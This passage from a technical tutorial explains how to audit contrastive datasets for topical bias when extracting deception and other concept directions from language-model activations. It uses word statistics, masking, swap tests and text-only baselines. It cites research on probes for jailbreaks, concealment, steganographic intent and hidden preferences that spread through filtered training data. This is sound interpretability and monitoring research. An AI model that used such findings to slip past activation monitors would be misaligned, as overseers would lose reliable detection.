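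The next step is to count, for each word, how many positive and how many negative texts contain it at least once. Total occurrences are a worse guide, because one passage about a cryptocurrency scam might use "wallet" thirty times, which would look like a pattern even though all thirty uses come from one passage in 200. That passage contributes one two-hundredth of its class's mean activation, and the text count gives it the same weight. Significance tests also assume independent observations, and repeated uses of a word in one passage are hardly independent. The text count loses some information, because thirty uses probably shift the passage's average activation further than one use would.

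The number of passages containing a word also depends on passage length. A word that occurs at random, on average once per 1,000 words, will appear in about 18% of 200-word passages and 33% of 400-word passages. If deceptive passages were twice as long as honest ones, nearly every word would seem associated with deception. So if almost all the top-ranked words are associated with the same class, the researcher should compare lengths first and perhaps count only the first 200 words of each passage. Length itself can also indicate the label. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

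### Measures of difference

Let $y_+$ and $y_-$ be the numbers of positive and negative texts that contain a word, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ the numbers of texts in the two classes. The simplest measure is the difference in document frequency, $y_+/n_+ - y_-/n_-$, which is the gap $p_+ - p_-$ for the word itself. A second is PMI. A third is the smoothed log-odds ratio,

$$\delta = \log\frac{y_+ + 0.5}{n_+ - y_+ + 0.5} \;-\; \log\frac{y_- + 0.5}{n_- - y_- + 0.5},$$

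where the added halves keep the result finite when a word is absent from one class. Dividing $\delta$ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score, which takes account of how much evidence there is:

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_+ + 0.5} + \dfrac{1}{n_+ - y_+ + 0.5} + \dfrac{1}{y_- + 0.5} + \dfrac{1}{n_- - y_- + 0.5}}}.$$

No published audit of a contrastive dataset seems to list topical words such as "financial" or "digital", so the counts below are fictional and extend the deception example. "Financial" appears in 60 of the 200 deceptive passages and 10 of the 200 honest ones. The smoothed odds are $60.5/140.5 = 0.431$ and $10.5/190.5 = 0.055$, and the natural logarithm of their ratio is 2.06. The standard error is 0.352, so $z = 5.8$.

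| Word | Deceptive texts | Honest texts | Gap (points) | PMI with "deceptive" (base 2) | Log-odds | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| financial | 60 | 10 | 25 | 0.78 | 2.06 | 5.8 |
| lied | 50 | 4 | 23 | 0.89 | 2.68 | 5.3 |
| digital | 44 | 8 | 18 | 0.76 | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| your | 120 | 84 | 18 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| escrow | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.22 | 1.5 |
| trail | 3 | 41 | −19 | −2.87 | −2.69 | −4.7 |

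Document frequency ranks "your" level with "digital", even though "your" is common on both sides. PMI ranks "escrow" first based on only four passages, giving it the highest value possible for two equal classes. The log-odds ratio also ranks "escrow" above "financial", and only the z-score and the gap rank it lower. "Trail" comes from the hikers in the honest passages. Words on the negative side matter as much as those on the positive side, because a direction that points away from hiking is also biased.

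The z-score comes from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared the words that Democrats and Republicans used in United States Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by difference in proportions, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one. Ranking by log-odds ratio put odd words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese" near the top. Ranking by z-score reflected the dispute much better. The top Republican words were about babies and the details of the procedure, and the top Democratic words were about women and their right to choose.

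Monroe and colleagues counted word occurrences in a large body of speech. They note that the two terms with $n - y$ in the denominator are negligible there, because any one word is a tiny fraction of the total. The terms do matter for text counts, where omitting them would raise the z-score of "your" from 3.6 to 5.1.

The z-score has its own weakness. It can give a low score to a word that occurs on only one side of a contrast, which is the kind of word an audit should catch. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked words by document frequency in their matched stories, with 200 English stories per side. In the contrast between admitting and hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 stories of admission and none of concealment, while "admit" appears in 76 and 18. Applied to these counts, the formula gives "admit" a z-score of 6.3 and "sorry" a z-score of 3.2, because the 0.5 added to the zero count for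 "sorry" accounts for most of its standard error. With a smoothing constant of 0.01, "sorry" would score 0.8.

The test that Gardner and colleagues use does not have this problem. For two equal classes it is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of texts that contain the word and $\hat p$ is the share of them that are positive. It gives 6.2 for "sorry" and 6.0 for "admit". (They count every appearance separately, which matters little in one-sentence hypotheses but would overstate the evidence in longer passages.) A researcher who ranks by the log-odds z-score should therefore also read the top of a list ranked by this test or by document frequency.

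Matched pairs need a different test, because a word that appears in both texts of a pair largely cancels from the difference. The test uses only the $k_+$ pairs with the word in the positive text alone and the $k_-$ pairs with it in the negative text alone, and its statistic is $(k_+ - k_-)/\sqrt{k_+ + k_-}$. For example, if "bank" appears in 90 positive (deceptive) texts and 80 negative texts, including both texts of 78 pairs, then $k_+ = 12$, $k_- = 2$, and the statistic is 2.7. Treating the two sets as independent would give a z-score of only 1.0 and hide the generator's tendency to add "bank" to the deceptive texts.

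### Rare words, function words and thousands of tests

Many audits handle rare words with a cut-off. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), which looks for annotation artifacts in clinical texts, drops words that occur fewer than five times and adds 50 to every count before computing PMI. Monroe and colleagues object that a cut-off removes only the most embarrassing entries, since the rarest words that qualify then top the list. The z-score instead moves rare words down the list gradually. For a concept direction, a single rare word is seldom a problem, because "escrow" in four passages is a gap of only two points. Fifty rare words related to fraud would be a problem, but finding that pattern requires counting topics.

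Researchers usually delete function words such as "the" and "of" with a stop list. Monroe and colleagues also reject this practice, because a typical list would remove "her" from a debate about abortion. *Patterns vs. Patients*, however, settled on single words with stop words removed as the most informative setting. In a contrastive dataset, pronouns and negations can reveal a difference in form. For example, "your" is more common in the deceptive passages because telephone fraudsters address their victims directly, while a story about a hike needs the word less often. When Scherbakov and colleagues removed 107 function words as a check, they kept pronouns and negations. It seems safest to list function words separately and read that list too.

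An informative prior makes common words less prominent without deleting them. Monroe and colleagues add to each word's count an amount proportional to the word's frequency in a larger reference collection, in their case Senate speeches on many topics, instead of adding the same constant to every count. This is like having already seen some texts in which both classes used the word at its normal rate. For text counts, the method adds, in each class, $mq$ to the number of texts with the word and $m(1-q)$ to the number without it, where $q$ is the share of reference texts that contain the word and $m$ is now the number of imaginary texts added to each class. If $m = 100$, and "financial" appears in 5% of reference texts and "your" in 50%, the z-score of "financial" falls only from 5.8 to 5.5, while that of "your" falls from 3.6 to 2.9.

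If the reference collection consisted of bank correspondence, with "financial" in half of the texts, the z-score of "financial" would drop to 4.5. General text is therefore a better reference than text from the domain the researcher suspects.

A vocabulary of several thousand words also requires several thousand tests. With 5,000 words and no real difference between the classes, about 250 would have a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 5,000 words and an overall error rate of 5%, it raises the threshold to about 4.4. Gardner and colleagues applied it to 28,000 words in SNLI at an overall rate of 1% and still found many deviations. In the table, "financial", "lied", "digital" and "trail" pass the 4.4 threshold, while "your" and "escrow" do not.

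A word that fails the test can still bias the vector. The threshold helps to distinguish systematic differences from sampling accidents, but the vector contains the gap in the actual sample either way. A word in 40 deceptive and 20 honest passages has a gap of 10 points and a z-score of only 2.7. In the two-axis model, 25 such gaps together matched the concept component, and a strict correction would miss all of them. It makes more sense to read the words in ranked order and continue well below the threshold.

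If the texts come from more than one source, it helps to score the words separately in each. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) computes each word's z-score on two benchmarks and ranks the words by the lower of the two, so a word must stand out in both to rank high. In a contrastive dataset, words that stand out in every source are more likely to belong to the concept than words that stand out in only one, which are more likely to come from that source's subject matter. The ranking would still include words that reflect a bias shared by all the sources.

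### Concept words and context words

The researcher should read perhaps ten sentences from each side that contain a high-ranking word before deciding what it means. Monroe and colleagues trace "bankruptcy", which looked like noise in the Senate speeches on abortion, to an amendment to a bankruptcy bill. The amendment was meant to stop abortion clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy.

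One way to sort the words is to imagine rewriting the passage with the opposite label and the same setting. A bank clerk who explains a fee honestly can use "financial" as easily as a fraudster can, so "financial" is a context word. "Lied" would normally disappear from an honest version, so it is a concept word, and its gap of 23 points is not a flaw in the dataset. Making "lied" equally common on both sides would mean adding remarks about lying to the honest passages.

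For some words, counting cannot show whether they belong to the concept. "Urgent" fits a fraudulent call but not the builder who plasters over damp, so whether it belongs depends on whether the researcher wants a direction for deception in general or for high-pressure fraud.

Published counts contain the same mixture. The examples below come from Scherbakov and colleagues; the last column is an interpretation and not part of their audit. (Steganography means hiding a message inside innocent-looking content.)

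| Contrast | Word or phrase | Stories with it, per 200 | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting or hiding an error | admit | 76 and 18 | Concept |
| Admitting or hiding an error | sorry | 39 and 0 | Unclear: one can admit an error without apologising |
| Self-preservation or selflessness | survival | 52 and 21 | Concept |
| Steganographic intent or benign obfuscation | channel | 57 and 10 | Unclear: the hidden channel, or a technical setting |
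| Steganographic intent or benign obfuscation | this isn't | 52 and 1 | Style of the writing |

Most of the listed words are concept words, as they should be when both stories share a setup. But the examples were chosen to show how vocabulary differs between the poles, so the list is weak evidence that topical words are rare in the other contrasts.

Gardner and colleagues would not exempt concept words, because they argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also be sarcastic. In their model, a biased collector rejects a fraction $r$ of the texts in which a word appears with its less usual label, so a share $1/(2 - r)$ of the remaining texts containing the word have the usual label. Of the 70 passages containing "financial", 60 are deceptive,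 which corresponds to $r = 0.83$, as if the researcher had discarded five out of six honest passages containing the word.

Their standard suits a test of understanding better than it suits a concept direction, because words are part of how people express a concept. It is still a useful warning, because a direction that depended mainly on "lied" would miss the builder, who may never say anything false. Only a test that masks such words can show whether a direction depends on them.

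Deleting the texts that contain a context word is a poor remedy. Gururangan and colleagues considered removing every contradiction with "no", but saw that the word would then appear mostly in the other two classes and become a new cue. In the deception dataset, deleting the 60 deceptive passages with "financial" would leave the word in none of the remaining 140 deceptive passages and in 10 of the 200 honest ones. Even if all 60 were about banking, 80 of the remaining 140 (57%) would be too, compared with 10% of the honest passages.

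### From words to topics

The next step is therefore to group context words that share a subject, such as "financial", "password", "account" and "escrow", and measure the share of texts on each side that are about that subject. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied such groups in reviews, calling them concepts, though they are topics in the terms used here. A classifier trained on enthusiastic reviews of burgers and salsa may wrongly predict that a complaint about a "Thai steak" is positive, even if neither word appeared in training, because the model represents words for food similarly.

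The topics were identified in two ways. The first was to find the words with the highest PMI for each topic. In a dataset of shoe reviews, those for size included "small", "sizing" and "9m". Clustering the leading words for several topics by the similarity of their vectors in a trained model produced small groups, each representing one topic. The second way was to have ChatGPT label each text with the topics it mentioned. ChatGPT did this twice, and only the labels on which both runs agreed were kept. Against human labels for "service" in restaurant reviews, ChatGPT was 90.4% accurate, close to the average agreement of 92.9% among five human annotators.

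Labeling whole texts by topic makes the imbalance much easier to see. For the 140 deceptive and 20 honest passages on banking or online accounts, the same formula gives a log-odds ratio of 3.02 and a z-score of 10.8, compared with a z-score of 5.8 for the strongest banking word in the table. Labeling also includes the passage that describes a fraudulent transfer without using any listed word.

Zhou and colleagues then measured whether the imbalance affected a classifier's predictions. For each label, they compared accuracy on texts with and without the topic, then subtracted the difference for negative reviews from the difference for positive ones. The result is zero if the topic has no effect, and positive if the classifier leans towards "positive" when the topic appears. For DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained on film reviews, the value was 12 percentage points for music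 and 2.5 for comedy. Reviews that mentioned music were more often positive in the original data. Greater imbalance did not always raise the value, however. When they trained on a version that kept only the positive reviews among those mentioning music, it fell to 8. A large gap in the counts is a reason to test a model for bias, but it does not predict the size of the effect.

### Differences without a word of their own

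Counting single words misses some differences between the classes. Suppose half the deceptive passages contain both "telephone" and "money" and the other half contain neither, while half the honest passages contain only "telephone" and the other half only "money". Each word then appears in half of each class, even though the two together determine the label. Counting two-word phrases helps only when the words are adjacent. Counting can also miss differences in tone or sentence structure, because they may be spread over many words whose frequencies each differ only slightly.

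Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, look for a dataset's bias in text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. They study answers from language models with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom or for Catholicism. Other models trained on these answers adopted the preference even though filters had removed every explicit mention of it. Jürß and Liò subtract the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt from each answer's embedding, then average the differences over the dataset. They list the 20 terms, from a vocabulary of 780, whose embeddings are closest to the average, and correct for terms that are close to every dataset.

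When the reference was an unbiased version of the model that wrote the answers, the list included a related term for 97% of the biases and produced false matches in 7% of the comparisons. The Matthews correlation was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When only other models were available as the reference, the best correlation was 0.46. Averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context, did worse in both cases, at 0.57 and about zero. Part of that gap is an artefact, because 149 of the 780 terms had no word vector.

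The natural way to adapt this method to a contrastive dataset is to subtract the mean embedding of the negative texts from that of the positive texts and list the terms nearest to the difference. Jürß and Liò did not test this. Each of their datasets had a single bias throughout. The difference between deceptive and honest passages would also contain deception itself, so the researcher would still have to sort the terms into concept and context. The method also often identifies a broad category instead of the exact subject. For example, it confused New York with the United Kingdom, and Reagan with Stalin. With the deception dataset, it would be more likely to return "finance" than to identify the caller who poses as the bank's security team.

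## Testing whether the direction depends on the words

A list of words that are more common in one class shows only that the direction could have picked up that class's vocabulary. To find out whether it did, the researcher has to test the direction itself. The options, from least to most work, are to train a classifier on the words alone, mask the distinctive words and recompute the direction, rewrite passages with different words, and score new passages that have the topic without the concept or the concept without the topic.

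### Classifying texts by their words alone

A text-only baseline is a classifier that learns from the same texts, labels and training split as the probe but never receives an activation. It usually uses TF-IDF scores, which count how often a word occurs in a text and give less weight to words that occur in most texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which trains probes to detect unsafe prompts, fits this kind of classifier to single words, to words plus adjacent pairs, and to sequences of three to five characters. It also scores the prompts by length alone. The classifier using character sequences predicted best, so the paper uses it as the baseline. Choosing the strongest version is fair because a weaker baseline would make the probe look better by comparison.

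Both texts in a matched pair should go in the same split, either training or test. If the training data contain only the honest version of a story about a bakery, the classifier associates "bakery" with honesty and rates the deceptive version in the test data as too honest. This makes the baseline look worse than it is.

How well words alone predict the label depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safety training), where slurs and stock phrases indicate the label. They did less well on sentiment, where praise can contain negative words, as in "not bad". *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares probes and word classifiers on the steps of models' written reasoning. The probes were better overall in all three models, but not at recognising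 decomposition, which the models express in stock phrases.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) includes several baselines for recognising ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Nearest mean activation | 52.1 |
| Probe on token embeddings, before the first layer | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF word classifier | 54.6 |
| Best probe, layer 11 | 63.6 |

The classifier that picks the emotion with the nearest mean activation is the most similar to a difference-in-means vector, and it did slightly worse than the word classifier. A researcher who plans to use a difference-in-means vector should therefore compare that vector with the word classifier rather than rely on a trained probe's result.

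A probe that beats the word-count baseline may still be detecting only the topic. Language models represent related words similarly, so a probe trained on passages with "escrow" may also recognise "overdraft", whereas a word classifier can use only the words in its training texts and so needs a lot of text. On toxicity, the TF-IDF classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000. With only 400 passages, a probe that detected nothing but banking could outperform the word counts. It could also do so on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic texts did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. This is evidence that the probe does not need the exact words of its training texts, but it could still depend on their subjects.

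### Word counts in 1,036 concept pairs

Scherbakov and colleagues ran a text-only test on all 1,036 of their concept pairs, using 200 English stories for each pole. For each pair, they subtracted one pole's mean TF-IDF scores for single words and two-word phrases from the other's, which gives the word-count equivalent of a difference-in-means vector. They computed this vector on four fifths of the stories and used it to score the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. The median AUROC was 0.986, and 92% of the pairs exceeded 0.90. Removing function words lowered the median only to 0.984. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.50 in the pairs they checked.

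So word counts separate the two poles almost perfectly in the typical pair, even though the stories share their setting and characters. Because the stories are matched this way, most of the separation probably comes from words that express the concept, such as "sorry" in stories about admitting an error. The AUROC alone can't confirm this, since it is just as high when the separation comes from context words.

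A low AUROC does not prove that the dataset is free of bias either. If the classes differ only in their share of banking texts, a perfect banking detector has an AUROC of

$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_+ - p_-).$$

In the two-axis example, noiseless scores began to misrank passages once the gap exceeded 25 percentage points. At a gap of 25 points, the formula gives only 0.625.

The least separable pairs are value or alignment distinctions whose poles use similar words, such as egoism against altruism (AUROC 0.719) and truthfulness against lying (0.834). These pairs also need more stories before their vectors converge. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors from four separate sets of 250 matched pairs agreed less when the poles had more similar word frequencies, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 in magnitude across three models. In every model, the slowest 5% of pairs to converge included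 truthfulness against lying, egoism against altruism, loyalty against betrayal, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralisation.

One explanation is that poles with similar wording also produce similar activations, so the same amount of noise or topical imbalance is larger relative to the difference between them. This would be a problem for anyone who wants a direction for deception. A small pilot can identify concepts with this problem, because the AUROC of vectors from eight stories per pole had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the eventual agreement.

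### Context-only baselines

To measure the setting's contribution separately, the researcher can remove the concept words and train the text-only classifier on the rest. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, used this design for tests of word meaning. A typical item asks whether "breed" has the same meaning in a sentence about entrepreneurs and in one about tulips. They trained BERT, an early language model, on three versions of each dataset: the full text, the context with the target word masked, and the target word alone. A fourth version masked everything, so the model could learn only how common each label was. The context bias is

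$$\mathrm{Bias}_C = \frac{M_C - M_L}{M_{Full} - M_L},$$

where $M_C$, $M_{Full}$ and $M_L$ are the scores with the context alone, with the full text and with everything masked. A ratio of 1 means that the context alone is as good as the full text.

Most of the datasets had a bias close to 1 for either the context or the target word. In two medical datasets, the model scored slightly higher with the target word alone than with the full text, because nearby words led it to wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also gave people the same masked texts, to distinguish biases inherent in a task from biases that a model learns from one dataset. In a set of English and Chinese word pairs, BERT scored 66% from context alone and 71% from the full text, while people scored 69% and 87.9%. If the score without any input is taken as 50%, the context bias is 0.76 for BERT and 0.50 for people.

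For the deception dataset, the context-only version would delete "lied", "pretended" and similar words from every passage. Labeling every banking passage deceptive is already 80% accurate, so if a classifier with the full text reached 90%, the context bias would be at least $(80-50)/(90-50) = 0.75$. This ratio describes what a newly trained classifier can learn from the setting, but another direction from the same dataset may depend on the setting more or less than that classifier does.

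### Masking words and recomputing the direction

A more direct test is to mask the distinctive words in all the texts, recompute the direction, and take its cosine with the original direction. Masking any words changes the activations somewhat, so the test needs a control that masks other words.

Scherbakov and colleagues did this for ten concept pairs with a wide range of lexical separability. They selected the 30 words whose document frequency leaned most towards each pole and replaced every occurrence of these 60 words with a random generic noun, such as "thing", "place" or "matter". The control replaced 60 other words, sampled from those that occur in at least five stories. They then recomputed the Qwen3-8B vectors from 200 English stories per pole. These are the results at layer 21, from the largest change to the smallest (the lexical AUROC excludes function words):

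| Concept | Cosine, distinctive words masked | Cosine, random words masked | Lexical AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-care | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AI as co-author | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Unit and dimensional analysis | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
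| Excessive validation | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

After masking, eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original vectors. The lexical AUROC poorly predicted how much a vector changed. Masking had about the same effect on self-preservation, the least separable concept, as on unit and dimensional analysis, one of the most separable. The direction for utilitarian push turned by 39 degrees, so a large part of it depended on the masked words.

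Masking the distinctive words probably replaced more text than masking the control words, because a control word can qualify by appearing in only five stories, while a distinctive word such as "survival" appears in dozens. This may explain part of the difference between the two cosines. A better control would sample words with the same total number of occurrences as the distinctive words. The mismatch makes the vectors look more dependent on distinctive words than they are, so it does not weaken the case that most of them survived the masking.

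*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), which compares two steering vectors for concealment, argues that a raw cosine can't be interpreted without a ceiling and a floor. Its ceiling is the cosine between vectors from two halves of the same data, and its floor is the 95th percentile of the absolute cosine with random directions, about 0.03. In a masking test, the vectors before and after masking come from the same stories and share their sampling noise, so the random-word control is a better ceiling than a split into halves. Compared with that control, a cosine of 0.91 is a clear change, even though it is far above the floor.

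### What a high cosine leaves open

Scherbakov and colleagues infer that the vectors capture the underlying concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary. The masking results support this for most of the ten pairs, but only for those 60 words. A direction can contain much more of the setting than the words on a short list.

In the two-axis example, the vector from the biased dataset is $(1, 1.2)$. Suppose masking "account", "password" and the other leading context words removes half of the banking component and none of the deception component. The new vector is $(1, 0.6)$, and its cosine with the old one is 0.94, about the same as for legalism. Despite this high cosine, the original direction is closer to banking than to deception, and the masked one still contains a good deal of banking. If masking halved both components, the cosine would be exactly 1, so it is also worth reporting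 the vector's length before and after masking.

Masking often leaves the subject of a text recognisable. A story about a fraudulent call to a bank customer still involves a caller, a balance and a transfer after "account" has become "thing". In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on abstracts of scientific papers from six fields. They masked words in order of rarity, as a proxy for how specific the words are to a field. In the final layers of two models, a linear boundary still separated most pairs of fields almost completely at masking thresholds of 50 to 60%. Computer science and electrical engineering, which share much of their vocabulary, stopped being separable at 10%. With several thousand dimensions, finding a boundary between two sets is easier than predicting the field of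 a new abstract, so the thresholds may overstate how well a subject survives masking, although they go far beyond masking 60 words.

Rerunning the text-only classifier on the masked texts is also useful. If its AUROC remains at 0.95, the masked texts still contain plenty of lexical information, and the high cosine is weak evidence about whether the direction needs words. The researcher can also mask context words and concept words in separate runs. A large change after masking "financial" and "digital" is evidence of contextual bias, but a large change after masking "lied" may only reflect how people usually express deception.

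Changing the language is a more drastic kind of masking because it replaces nearly every word. When Scherbakov and colleagues left one of their five languages out of the extraction and used the resulting vector to score stories in that language, the median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999. They also examined which output words each vector promotes. For Qwen3-8B, 376 vectors promoted a token in a script that does not occur in the stories, and in 144 cases they found tokens related to the concept. The vector for cooperation, for example, promoted the Korean word for "together". This is strong evidence that the vectors do not depend on particular spellings. However, a vector for banking would probably pass the same tests, because it could detect a Spanish story about a bank and promote the Korean word for "money".

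The vectors depended slightly on language. In Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two poles was not quite the same in Mandarin as in the other four languages, and the discrepancy was 9 to 12% of the vector's length.

Two further measurements seem to bear on the setting, but neither rules out a topic component. The first compares each vector with a "shared-situation direction", the average of the two poles' means minus the mean of all stories. The two directions were almost at right angles in every layer, with a mean cosine of 0.00. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the means of the two poles, measured from the mean of all stories. Then

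$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m_+ + m_-)\cdot(m_+ - m_-) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert m_+\rVert^2 - \lVert m_-\rVert^2\big).$$

The right angle therefore means only that both poles are equally far from the overall mean, which can be true whether they differ only in the concept or also in the setting.

The other measurement concerns the MLPs, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Scherbakov and colleagues pushed an MLP's input a short distance along a direction and measured how far the output moved along the same direction. At the tenth layer block, the MLP counteracted 33 to 34% of the push along directions for distinctive words, compared with 16 to 19% along concept and shared-situation directions. They take the difference between words and concepts as support for their interpretation. But the MLP counteracted shared-situation directions no more than concept directions, so this mechanism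 would not filter out a story's setting. It also counteracted random directions as strongly as those for distinctive words, which suggests the effect is not specific to vocabulary.

The pattern is similar for individual tokens. In the early layers, a token's projection on the concept vector correlates at 0.36 with whether the token is a typical word for one of the poles. This correlation falls to 0.075 by the output. But at block 22, the projection correlates at 0.44 with the typical words that came earlier in the story. Middle layers rely less on the current word because they carry information forward from previous words, and a context word can affect later tokens in the same way.

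### Vocabulary in steered text

Scherbakov and colleagues also counted words in Qwen3-8B's answers while steering the model. For each of 20 concept pairs, they picked the 20 words most associated with the concept in the stories, excluding common English words, and measured their share of all words in the answers. The steering strength is a fraction of the typical length of an activation. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the answer expresses the concept, how well it stays on the subject of the prompt and how fluently it reads.

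| Steering strength | Share of concept-associated words | Mean steering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87% | – |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

At the highest steering strength, the share of concept-associated words rose for all 20 pairs and more than doubled on average. Between strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, the model used many more of these words, but the steering score hardly improved. Across pairs, the increase in these words had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the steering score. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that using more concept-associated words does not by itself indicate a better answer.

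With 20 pairs, though, a correlation of 0.36 is imprecise. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are consistent with no relationship or a strong one. The score also falls with repetition and loss of relevance, both of which can accompany heavy use of a few words.

A vector for admitting errors should make the model say "sorry" more often. To look for contextual bias, the researcher would count context words separately, on prompts unrelated to the setting. If a deception vector made the model mention passwords in a story about gardening, that would suggest the vector has a banking component.

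### Swapping the words in a passage

A swap test changes one element of a passage and measures how much the passage's score changes. To test for context, the researcher keeps the deception but moves it to another setting. For example, a caller who poses as the bank's security team and asks for a password becomes a stranger who poses as a plumber and asks for the door key. To test for the concept, the researcher keeps the setting but removes the deception, so the caller really is from the bank and asks for nothing improper.

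In the two-axis example, the score along the difference in means $(1, 1.2)$ falls by 2.4 when the setting changes and by 1 when the deception disappears, so it depends more than twice as much on the setting as on deception. Along the linear discriminant $(4, 1.41)$, the score changes by 2.8 for the setting and 4 for deception. A direction for deception alone would show no change for the setting. Unlike the cosine after masking, this comparison measures both influences in the same units, and it works on a finished direction without access to the original dataset.

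Liu and colleagues ran a small swap test on 11 items. They replaced each target word with a different word that human annotators had guessed from the context, which changed the correct answer. BERT kept its original answer in 7 of the 11 items, evidence that it was relying mainly on the surrounding sentence.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used swaps to test probes that detect harmful requests. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but a classifier based on single words and word pairs also reached 84 to 100%. To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

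The rewritten requests are harmless, so a correct probe should not flag them. Across three models and eight combinations of datasets, the probes classified only 8 to 37% of them correctly. Wang, Wei and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless requests to change their instructional phrasing. In the six cases reported, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. This control shows that the phrasing caused many of the false alarms.

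The probes may still have responded partly to harmful words. They flagged nearly all of the original requests, and replacing the harmful content lowered that rate by 7 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model and data. Some rewritten requests may also have remained suspicious, because the instructions asked for replacements that looked or sounded like the harmful words. Comparing the probes' scores as well as their verdicts would have shown how much the harmful words and the rest of the request each contributed.

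### Separating the topic from the concept

The test that takes the most work uses new passages that reverse the dataset's pairing of topic and concept. For the deception dataset, these are honest passages about banking and deceptive passages about anything else. The researcher computes the AUROC on these two groups alone, so that a direction cannot score well by tracking the topic.

| Direction, with noise | AUROC, dataset's own mix | AUROC, honest banking against deceptive other settings |
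|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Concept axis alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The values come from the two-axis example with the same noise as before. The three directions score about the same on the dataset's own mix, but the difference-in-means direction scores far below chance on the new passages. If the writers or generator don't produce both groups in a comparable style, the test introduces a new bias.

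The safe part of XSTest, a public set of prompts, already provides half of this test for harmfulness. It contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of these questions as harmful. The researcher also needs harmful requests in innocent wording, because a probe that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on the harmless questions alone.

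*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on queries whose wording suggests the wrong label. Before an AI assistant answers a request, the probes predict whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. One query states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the assistant needs to search live inventory, but the answer is in the query. GPT-5 wrote the queries and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them. Choo and colleagues fixed the final set of 220 before evaluating any classifier on it.

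They compared the probes with three baselines trained on the same 1,600 queries: word counts (single words and adjacent pairs), n-grams (the same features plus character sequences), and sentence embeddings from a separate model, E5. They reported both joint accuracy, which requires all three labels to be right, and target-axis accuracy, which requires only the label that the misleading phrase concerns to be right.

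| Queries and measure | Llama 3.1 8B probe | Word counts | N-grams | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary queries, joint | 94.0% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| 220 misleading queries, joint | 60.5% | 38.6% | 35.9% | 37.3% |
| 220 misleading queries, target axis | 79.1% | 61.8% | 62.3% | 62.3% |

Probes on three other models had joint accuracies of 58 to 62% on the misleading queries, so the advantage is not limited to Llama. This advantage is good evidence that the activations contain information about these labels that the baselines do not capture. But the queries were designed to mislead any method that relies on surface cues, so the word classifiers were bound to do badly. The classifier based on word counts was right only 44% of the time about whether a request needs processing, below the 50% expected from guessing.

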